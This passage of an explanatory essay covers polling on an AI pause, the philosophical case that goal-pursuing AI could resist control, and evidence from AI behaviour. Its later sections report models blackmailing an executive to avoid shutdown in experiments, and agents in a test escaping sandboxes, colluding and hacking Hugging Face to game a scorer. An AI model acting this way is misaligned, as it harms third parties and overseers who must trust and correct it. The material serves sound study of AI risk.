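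Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that the audience explains part of the difference. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, most Americans had turned against new data centres, and 77 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates. Some people who shared a warning about extinction may therefore have been angry with the AI industry for other reasons. Lichtenberg also cautions that when a claim spreads because people keep seeing it, agreement can seem wider than it is.

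### How many Americans want AI to slow down?

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before Coxon's post and before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 63 per cent held this view, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow and 16 per cent were not sure. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast.

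The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked again in the autumn, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives their October results: 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The pollsters offered slightly different answer choices, so a change of a few points between them means little. A majority already existed in February, so the summer's events can't have created it, although they may have changed people's reasons or made them feel more strongly.

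People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A poll from a year earlier looks more favourable to a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), released alongside the institute's statement on superintelligence, 64 per cent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe.

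But 73 per cent of the same sample supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. The two figures add up to 137 per cent, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both. Respondents rated each approach separately and did not have to choose one. Many probably wanted some kind of caution and agreed to whatever form the pollster described.

The wording of a poll question can also make caution very hard to reject. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of people in an Axios Harris poll wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23 per cent chose the alternative, which was to rush and risk mistakes.

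### Which fear comes first depends on the question

The poll for the Future of Life Institute is the most detailed on people's reasons. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran it, published the full results as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The poll first described "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which was roughly what the institute calls superintelligence. Respondents then rated a list of risks as good or bad reasons not to develop each kind.

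Other pollsters asked different questions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters to choose between two worries. In a 2026 survey reported by Semafor, Gallup and Bentley University asked what AI would do to jobs. CBS News (2026) asked in May what people thought AI companies were trying to achieve.

| Poll | Who answered | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
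| Bryson Gillette, superhuman AI | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Is this a good reason not to develop it? | Extinction 66%; AI impossible to control 66%; power for whoever creates it 65%; AI replacing human decision-making 65% |
| Bryson Gillette, expert-level AI | The same people | Is this a good reason not to develop it? | AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways 64%; concentrated wealth and power 63%; mass unemployment 61%; military surveillance and automated weapons 61% |
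| YouGov, cited by the Future of Life Institute | US adults, March 2025 | Are you concerned that AI could cause this? | Power concentrated in technology companies 74%; end of the human race 37% |
| AP-NORC, reported by Fortune | US adults, autumn 2026 | How important is it that the government ensures this? | AI under human control, about 80%; protection for workers, about the same |
| Foundation for American Innovation | US voters | Which worries you more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control? | Voters leaned towards economic disruption |
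| Gallup and Bentley, reported by Semafor | US adults, 2026 | Will AI reduce the number of US jobs over ten years? | Nearly 80% said yes |
| CBS News | 2,064 US adults, 13 to 15 May 2026 | Are AI companies encouraging AI's use for this? | Replacing workers 78%; giving themselves more power 78% |

Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey rated the risks on each list about equally. Only five points separate the highest-rated risk from the lowest on each list, and the margin of error is 2.2 points either way. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless headed its summary with the finding that "replacement" and "extinction" were the top reasons. Mass unemployment is missing from the superhuman list, so respondents could not rate it against extinction. Neither list has an item on criminals or terrorists, which leaves out most of what people usually mean by misuse.

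Bryson Gillette's and YouGov's figures differ most on extinction. Two thirds of adults told Bryson Gillette that extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, but only 37 per cent told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. These answers are compatible, because concern depends partly on how likely something seems. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone may not be concerned about it, but may still consider the possibility a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette had also just told its respondents that critics warned of "extreme risks".

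The gap on power is much smaller, 65 per cent against 74, and in the other direction. People deal with large technology companies every day, so they can worry about them without imagining a future machine. Power ranks far ahead of extinction on YouGov's question, but the two are level on Bryson Gillette's.

How jobs and control compare also depends on whether a poll forces a choice between them. When AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers came out about equal. When the Foundation for American Innovation made voters choose, they leaned towards the economy. Separate ratings are better for finding the most widely held motive because they show how many people hold each worry, while a forced choice shows which worry is stronger when the two compete. On that evidence, the fear of losing control is about as widespread as the fear for jobs.

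The Gallup and CBS questions are weaker evidence of motive because the answers show what people expect and whom they distrust, not why they would support a pause. A person can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still not want anyone to slow it down. Someone who believes that AI companies are after power might want stricter antitrust law instead of a pause.

People who know more about AI appear more worried about control. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what current systems could do. Among the highest scorers, 79 per cent called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the lowest scorers. Among reasons not to develop expert-level AI, mass unemployment ranked last for high scorers, at 67 per cent, but third for low scorers, at 53 per cent. However, the test included questions on whether AI can already deceive humans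 and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already believed the warnings about control would have answered those correctly and been more likely to count as knowledgeable, so the results don't establish that knowledge shifts people's worries from jobs to control.

Experts' answers shift with wording too. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. When the question specified humans losing control of AI as the cause, the figure was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to believe.

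### Why people with different fears want the same thing

In a personal blog post, *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, Robert O'Callahan (2023) argued that delay is useful against almost any harm that comes from AI moving quickly. O'Callahan, a programmer at Google who signed the 2023 letter, listed three groups of supporters, who feared extinction, mass unemployment and malicious use. He took all three fears seriously. He argued that workers need time to learn new skills, and that everyone needs time to build defences against new kinds of scams, hacks and warfare.

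O'Callahan thought that the risk of extinction alone justified the letter's measures "and more", and that the social and economic problems taken together were also enough reason to slow AI down. So he would still have favoured a slowdown if either problem had been solved. But his remedies for the two differed somewhat. For unemployment, he wrote of slowing both development and mass deployment, while the letter's pause covered only development.

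People also tend to fear the part of AI they can see. Coxon worked with models that recognised his colleagues' tests. The academics Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had different worries partly because they had different expertise. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and that he could picture driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, but a poll that allowed him one answer would have recorded only his concern about jobs.

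Campaigners who want allies have no reason to make supporters choose among their concerns. Koppel described the 2023 letter as an attempt to get as many people on board as possible "with some common ground". Signing took little commitment, and most signatories did not expect a pause to happen, so they had little reason to settle what it should achieve or when it should end.

The differences would matter more if a pause began, because supporters would then have to agree on when to lift it. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 34 per cent of adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superhuman AI only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, and another 30 per cent wanted nobody ever to build it. The institute adds the two groups together to get its 64 per cent. The first group appear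 to be worried mainly about safety and control, since they would drop their objection once somebody had established both. The second group would still object. Some of them may not believe that anyone could give such an assurance, and others may object to superhuman AI even if it is perfectly obedient.

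## Why might an AI that pursues goals be hard to control?

People who would accept superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed that it was controllable presumably think it might not be. The usual argument for that view has four premises:

1. A highly capable AI system can have almost any goal.
2. Most goals are easier to achieve for a system that stays in operation and gains resources and options.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended.
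4. When a system more capable than its overseers goes wrong, people may be unable to undo the damage.

If all four are true, well-meaning developers could build a system that resists correction and discover this only when they could no longer correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend a strong version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), concluding that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. The case for a pause can rest on much less certainty.

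A system can have a goal, in this argument, without consciousness or feelings, as Lena's agent did when it pursued her refund.

### Intelligence does not settle the goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the first premise the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, so you can infer almost nothing about a system's final goals from its intelligence, or the reverse. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A highly intelligent system could aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

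He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't have a very complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, a system could be very good at planning and still lack what it needs to grasp them. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning.

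The more serious difficulty is that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to aim at that task than at any of the countless other possible goals. Bostrom says we can predict a system's goals from its designers' goals if the designers are competent. He also thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values, but that was easier to believe in 2012, before developers trained models on enormous amounts of human writing. The first premise therefore establishes only that capability doesn't guarantee good goals, and whether bad goals are likely depends on training.

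### Why different goals could lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained the second premise with a chess-playing robot in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said that without careful design, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". An unplugged robot can't win games, so a robot that chooses whatever leads to more wins will try to stop people from unplugging it. More computers would improve its chess, so it will also try to break into other machines and copy itself onto them.

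Omohundro's list of such tendencies also includes improving itself and protecting its own goals. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he calls them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He therefore allows that designers could remove them, but he doubts that simple barriers would work, because a capable system would treat a barrier as another problem to solve.

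Bostrom calls the same idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with many different final goals have reason to adopt the same intermediate ones. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people have an urge to fill in a tax return, but nearly everyone does it, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost anything else they want. Similarly, an AI that places no value on its own survival could still avoid shutdown if it had a goal that extended some way into the future and could advance that goal more by continuing to run.

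Goals could also make a system hard to retrain. If developers replaced its goal, it would stop working towards the current one, so the current goal could give it a reason to resist retraining. Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal to make its promises or threats believable.

Some philosophers reject this part of the argument. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that abandons its goal is not failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper replied that the systems to fear are those that care about an outcome as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Someone who cares in that way would presumably refuse a pill that made murder appealing, whether or not taking it would be irrational. If so, the paper may be right about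 rationality without having shown that such systems would let people change them.

A more damaging objection is that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with most of what he wants, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

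The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: (1) power would help agents with many goals, (2) such agents are likely to pursue power, and (3) they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports fears of catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

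Some defenders reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with so few drawbacks that it would hardly ever be worth doing without them. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there would be few is guessing at the agent's desires. That seems only partly right, because a more capable system would also acquire the same resources faster and with less risk of failing, which matters for most goals. But Thorstad's point about the bank stands, and it makes the second premise depend on the third. His other values keep him from robbing banks, and whether an AI would hold back for the same reason depends on whether training gives it such values too.

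### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked what an agent with no instincts would do if it made the best choices for whatever goal it had, because some researchers had dismissed the fear of power-seeking machines as a projection of human instincts.

Suppose a cleaning robot comes to a fork. One branch leads to its off switch, which shuts it down permanently. The other leads to a kitchen, a hall and a study, and the robot will stay for good in whichever room it picks. The journey can therefore end in four ways.

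We describe the robot's goal by giving each ending a reward, a number that measures how well it serves the goal. Since we know nothing about the goal, we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. The robot maximizes its average reward over the long run, so it heads for the ending with the highest number. Each ending is equally likely to have that number, so "off" is best one time in four, and the branch with the rooms is best three times in four. With *n* rooms the figure is *n*/(*n* + 1), so 99 rooms would make the second branch best 99 times in 100. The robot usually avoids "off" because most of the possible endings are rooms, not because it fears being off.

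Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that does not depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 8, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. In six of these, "off" gets the 8 and the robot should switch itself off. Swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for one of the three rooms moves the 8 to that room, and the robot should go there instead. Each of the six assignments that favour "off" therefore corresponds to three that favour staying on, for a total of 18.

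The general theorem uses swaps like these. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of a smaller set, so that the smaller set would fit inside it if we relabelled some states. Then, under certain conditions on how the sets relate to other outcomes, at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Our robot's three-to-one ratio is higher than the theorem guarantees because the larger set contains three copies of the smaller one.

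Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it as, roughly, the reward an agent could expect from a given position if it chose perfectly, averaged over many possible goals. With rewards between 0 and 1, a position with only one possible ending scores 1/2, and a position with a free choice between two scores 2/3. The best choice is usually the one that gives the agent more power, but not always. In one of their examples, the route with more power is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

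The result also applies to a version of Pac-Man with the same rules but without the usual score. For most reward functions, an agent that cares about the long run should avoid the ghost that is about to kill it, because staying alive leaves thousands of later outcomes open.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
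- The agent chooses perfectly.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. If it cared only about its very next reward, extra options later on would make no difference.
- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.
- Every reshuffled version of the rewards counts equally when we say what "most" of them favour.

Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They note that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole environment. They only conjecture that agents with long time horizons would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so the rewards of real systems are not an arbitrary sample.

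### What the theorem leaves open about trained systems

Thorstad's most persuasive criticism concerns that last assumption. Suppose he can either help an old woman across the street or rob her, and he values these at 1 and −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime. But the longer list doesn't make him more dangerous, because nothing in his upbringing shuffled his values. Similarly, the number of possible reward functions that favour resisting shutdown indicates how likely a system is to resist only if training could easily have produced those functions.

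In a forum discussion, Jannes Elstner accepted a similar point, that Turner's own work concerns a collection of possible agents rather than any particular one. He added that later work by Victoria Krakovna extends the theorems towards individual trained agents. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms to apply to such extensions too.

His second criticism is that the result depends on how we count states. Suppose the robot's off branch led to nine harmless states instead of one, and in each the robot counted a different flock of sheep forever. If each state had its own independently drawn reward, the off branch would be best nine times in twelve. Thorstad calls this kind of place Dreamland. If the theorem describes real agents, engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. But a clever agent might regard all the flocks as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good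 guide to its behaviour.

A defender could reply that goals are likely to concern the differences between the rooms but not those between the flocks. This is plausible, and most people who find the original example convincing probably have it in mind. But it is an assumption about real systems' goals that does not follow from the theorem.

Even an agent that avoids shutdown would not necessarily harm anyone. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are, and Thorstad notes that an agent could seek power in order to save the whales. Anyone arguing that such an agent would disempower humans must also show that its goals conflict with ours and that it would let nothing stop it from pursuing them.

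Gallow grants more to the other side by assuming that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He calls the agent Sia. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. But in a series of choices, she leans towards acts that leave more choices for later, like the robot at the fork. If she can take today's prize or wait for later ones, she will probably wait, since today's prize would have to beat all the later ones. Gallow also finds a tendency to leave less to chance and, in many simple cases, a tendency for Sia to keep her present desires.

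Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources. Suppose Sia, his hypothetical AI, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, her tendency to favour options that lead to more choices would make her play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either. He concludes that the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

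Another of his results is less comforting. If Sia may care about anything that distinguishes her options, including the choice itself, then each of four available acts has at least a one in eight chance of being the one she prefers. That would be a very high risk if one of the acts were a disaster for people. This minimum falls quickly as the number of acts grows, and it assumes random desires, which no developer is trying to produce. So both the alarming and the reassuring results depend on how far training narrows the range of goals.

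### Training can reward the wrong thing

Developers adjust a modern AI system in many small steps until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing a goal into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted, and expect the results to differ from what the developers intended.

An AI can learn to do something its designers didn't intend if they measure its success wrongly. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini collect several cases in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Researchers who wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. In a boat-racing game, another system earned points for hitting targets, so it circled in a lagoon hitting the same ones instead of finishing the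 race. A third system, which had to grasp a ball to win the approval of human judges, learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it had succeeded.

Stuart Russell made the same point about much more capable systems in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Thorstad quotes. In his example, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

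A system can also learn the wrong goal when the measure is right, because two things happened to go together during training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a system that had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could collect shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Another system learned to go to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually was, and kept some of this habit even after researchers had sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training.

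Power-seeking could also arise directly from training. Training that rewards a result also rewards whatever reliably leads to it, so an AI system may come to pursue the means for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call it a "disturbing possibility" that systems could come to value power in this way. Such a system would not need to work out that power is useful, so objections to that reasoning would not apply to it.

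Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini nevertheless think newer systems have largely escaped these problems. In 2023 they wrote about language agents, which combine a language model with files that hold the agent's goals, memories and plans in ordinary English that people can read. Researchers had filled a simulated town called Smallville with such agents. One agent, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running for election and spent it persuading the neighbours to vote for him. If you tell an agent like this to put the red bricks on the blue ones, the language model has enough common sense not to count flipping a brick over as success.

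Thorstad makes a similar argument. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect all living people with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is a good reply to Russell's example as he wrote it, because it is now hard to believe that a system could cure cancer but not understand what people meant by the request. But a system can understand what people want without aiming at it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Lena's agent knew what "refund" meant when it claimed that she was ill. GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what the model says when asked a moral question directly, but weaker evidence of what it would do when it meets obstacles in the middle of a long task.

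Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also relied on some features of 2023 language agents. They assumed that nobody would tell the language model it was driving an agent, so it would have no reason to steer the agent towards goals of its own. Developers now train models specifically to work as agents, and models are becoming harder to monitor, as Jacob Coxon complained when he left Anthropic. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw part of this, saying that companies would have an incentive to invest in systems trained by reward if language agents performed worse. They suggested adding reward-based training for narrow tasks, which would bring back some of the old problem.

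Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify their optimism by adjusting an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Assuming that someone builds AI that rivals humans across the board, Carlsmith gave a 40 per cent chance that it would be much harder to build safely than unsafely. If so, he gave a 65 per cent chance that some systems would seek power, then a 40 per cent chance that this would permanently disempower humanity, and a 95 per cent chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third figures to a tenth of their value and halve the second, which gives 0.05 per cent. Milder cuts give 1.9 per cent. They offer both results as illustrations, and the two differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

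### Failures that people may be unable to undo

Most technologies become safe partly because people learn from failures. When a bridge collapses, engineers find out why and close other bridges of the same design. This could be harder to do with an AI that pursues goals, because it might resist being shut down.

If the first three premises hold, a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent people from correcting it, and greater capability would make it better at doing so. It would also have a reason to behave well for as long as people could still change it. As Thorstad concedes, a system that aimed to disempower humanity would not benefit from announcing its plan. The first failure developers saw might therefore be one they could not repair. In *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues listed the irreversible loss of human control among the risks of systems that act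 and pursue goals on their own.

A natural objection is that weaker systems come first, so their failures should give people time to learn. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect people to catch power-seeking early by reading agents' plans. They suggest that a less capable AI could check the plans automatically and stop any agent whose plan looked dangerous. A reader of an online version of their paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, wondered whether such safeguards would be too slow for companies to remain competitive. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that people could lose power to AI in several ways that fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

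Early failures would help only if developers understood what had caused them and could apply the lesson to much stronger systems. Training away the misbehaviour they could see might leave hidden misbehaviour in place. This premise has the least formal support of the four, since neither the theorem nor Gallow's results cover a contest between an AI and its overseers. But it also has to establish the least, because learning by trial and error requires some assurance that the errors will be survivable, and even a modest chance that they won't be removes that assurance.

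### A proposal not to build long-term planning agents

Based on this argument, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These are systems that choose plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period. The five researchers, who include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, also want mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

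An AI might be especially hard to control if its goals are long-term. Bostrom's argument about survival requires a goal that extends into the future, and Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown requires an agent that cares about the long run. The milk-fetching AI in Gallow's example has little use for power because its task will soon be over. An agent with years to pursue its goal could spend the early ones gaining resources and still achieve more overall. Cohen and colleagues argue that such an agent would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it had the chance.

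The proposal calls for a prohibition rather than a testing regime because its drafters doubt that tests would reveal the danger. Testing an agent in a sealed environment shows how it behaves when it has no real chance of escape, but giving it a real chance may cause the harm that the testers are trying to rule out. The proposal's summary therefore describes systems that people "cannot" safely test.

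The limit proposed by Cohen and colleagues applies to a kind of system, so a very capable model that didn't plan over long periods could fall outside it. The limit in the 2023 pause letter depended only on how powerful a model was. Fear of losing control explains why Cohen and colleagues chose a different limit, while concerns about job losses, propaganda and the power of technology companies would not. This makes their proposal unusually clear evidence of its motive.

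If, as they argue, an agent's good behaviour in tests is no evidence that it is safe, it is hard to see what evidence would ever justify building one. Their core proposal has no end date, so it is closer to a ban than to a pause. One alternative is to seek assurance in a system's design instead of its behaviour, and another is to build a different kind of system. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach and suggests, as a safer path, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

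Thorstad objects to such policies because strong measures need correspondingly strong arguments, and he thinks the argument from power-seeking is not yet strong enough. Cohen and colleagues would presumably answer that when nobody can safely test a product, whoever wants to build it should bear the burden of proof. Much of the disagreement is about this burden, so two people could agree on every step of Turner and colleagues' proof, and on its limits, and still disagree about who has to show what before development continues.

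### Which premises does a pause need?

The case for a pause depends only on a weak version of the first premise, that making a system more capable does not by itself make its goals good. This holds whether or not a superintelligence could devote itself to counting sand, and few of the critics deny it.

The second premise, instrumental convergence, can also be weaker than Bostrom's version, but the case for a pause is hard to make without it. If wrong goals gave a system no reason to resist people, most training errors would produce something like the boat in the lagoon, which is useless and easy to switch off. Instrumental convergence could lead a system with an ordinary training error to resist human control. The premise need not hold for most possible goals, as long as it holds for a fair share of those that training might actually produce. However, a system that had learned to value power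 for its own sake would be dangerous even without instrumental convergence.

The case for a pause depends most on the third premise. If developers could reliably give a system the goal they intended, they could also make it accept correction and shutdown, and the first two premises would no longer be a reason to stop. That is why many proposals make safety or control a condition for lifting the pause. The third premise is also the one that research could make false, and a pause is meant to provide time for that research.

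Without the fourth premise, there would still be a case for regulation, but little case for halting development in advance, because companies could release systems, see what went wrong and fix them, as they do with most other products.

The case for stopping doesn't require the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. James Koppel considers even a one per cent chance of extinction too high. By that standard, Carlsmith's 10 per cent would justify stopping, as would the more pessimistic of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's two figures, but not the more optimistic one. All of these numbers are guesses, and they depend heavily on what training does to a system's goals, an empirical question that philosophers can't answer by argument alone.

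Anyone who wants a permanent ban must also believe that nobody will ever learn to train such systems reliably, or that people should not build them even if someone does. Supporters of only a pause have to believe that developers do not yet know how to train them reliably but could learn during the pause.

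## Have AI systems behaved as that argument predicts?

If that argument is right, agents with ordinary tasks should sometimes acquire access nobody gave them, get around rules that block them, and try to keep themselves running when that helps the task. Until 2026, most of the evidence came from experiments in invented settings, but it now includes break-ins at real companies.

### Blackmail at an invented company

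Lynch and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiments, which Anthropic published as *Agentic Misalignment*. They had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model's goal is to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut it down at five o'clock and replace it, and that he is having an affair.

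Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. All these runs repeated one scenario, so The Jerusalem Post is wrong to describe the top figure as a share of "tested scenarios". The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and failure.

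They also ran controls in which nobody planned to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the company's. The model almost never misbehaved in these, which is roughly what we would expect from instrumental convergence. But some models also blackmailed Johnson when the new model would have pursued the same goal, and an agent that cared only about that goal would have had no reason to prevent the replacement.

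In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that researchers in both fields read human traits into their subjects, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They want more rigorous studies and do not rule out that AI systems could scheme.

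The complaint about anecdotes applies less to Lynch and colleagues, who ran their scenarios many times and varied the conditions. The complaint about over-interpretation is harder to dismiss, because a model that writes a blackmail email may only be continuing the story its prompt began. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction, although what a model writes about its beliefs is weak evidence of what causes its behaviour.

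According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic has since attributed the threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer behave this way. If that is correct, the models were imitating a familiar character more than reasoning about how to achieve a goal, which supports the critics. It also supports the premise that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend, since nobody at Anthropic wanted that character. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described less dramatic cases, including an agent that altered records and another that hid a code change.

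### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident began with a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, where they were supposed to work alone. It also switched off safeguards that its public products have, so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

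Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and nearly all the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents on an internal OpenAI service. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

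Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the public paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they divided into teams to find ways to fool the scorer and began looking outside OpenAI for clues about how it worked.

They looked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, among other places. An agent found publicly exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts and shared them. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents were attacking the company.

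The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal passwords and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions, and the material the agents reached included five customer datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had released. The agents also used four accounts on four other services and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

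The attack gained the agents nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they found their answers. The answers they already had would have passed.

### What the agents wrote, and what OpenAI said

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another decided not to harm real infrastructure, then changed its mind when a fellow agent posted "GO". Others refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

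The behaviour of some AI agents closely fits parts of the argument. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and passwords because these might be useful to the group, although no one had told them to value these things.

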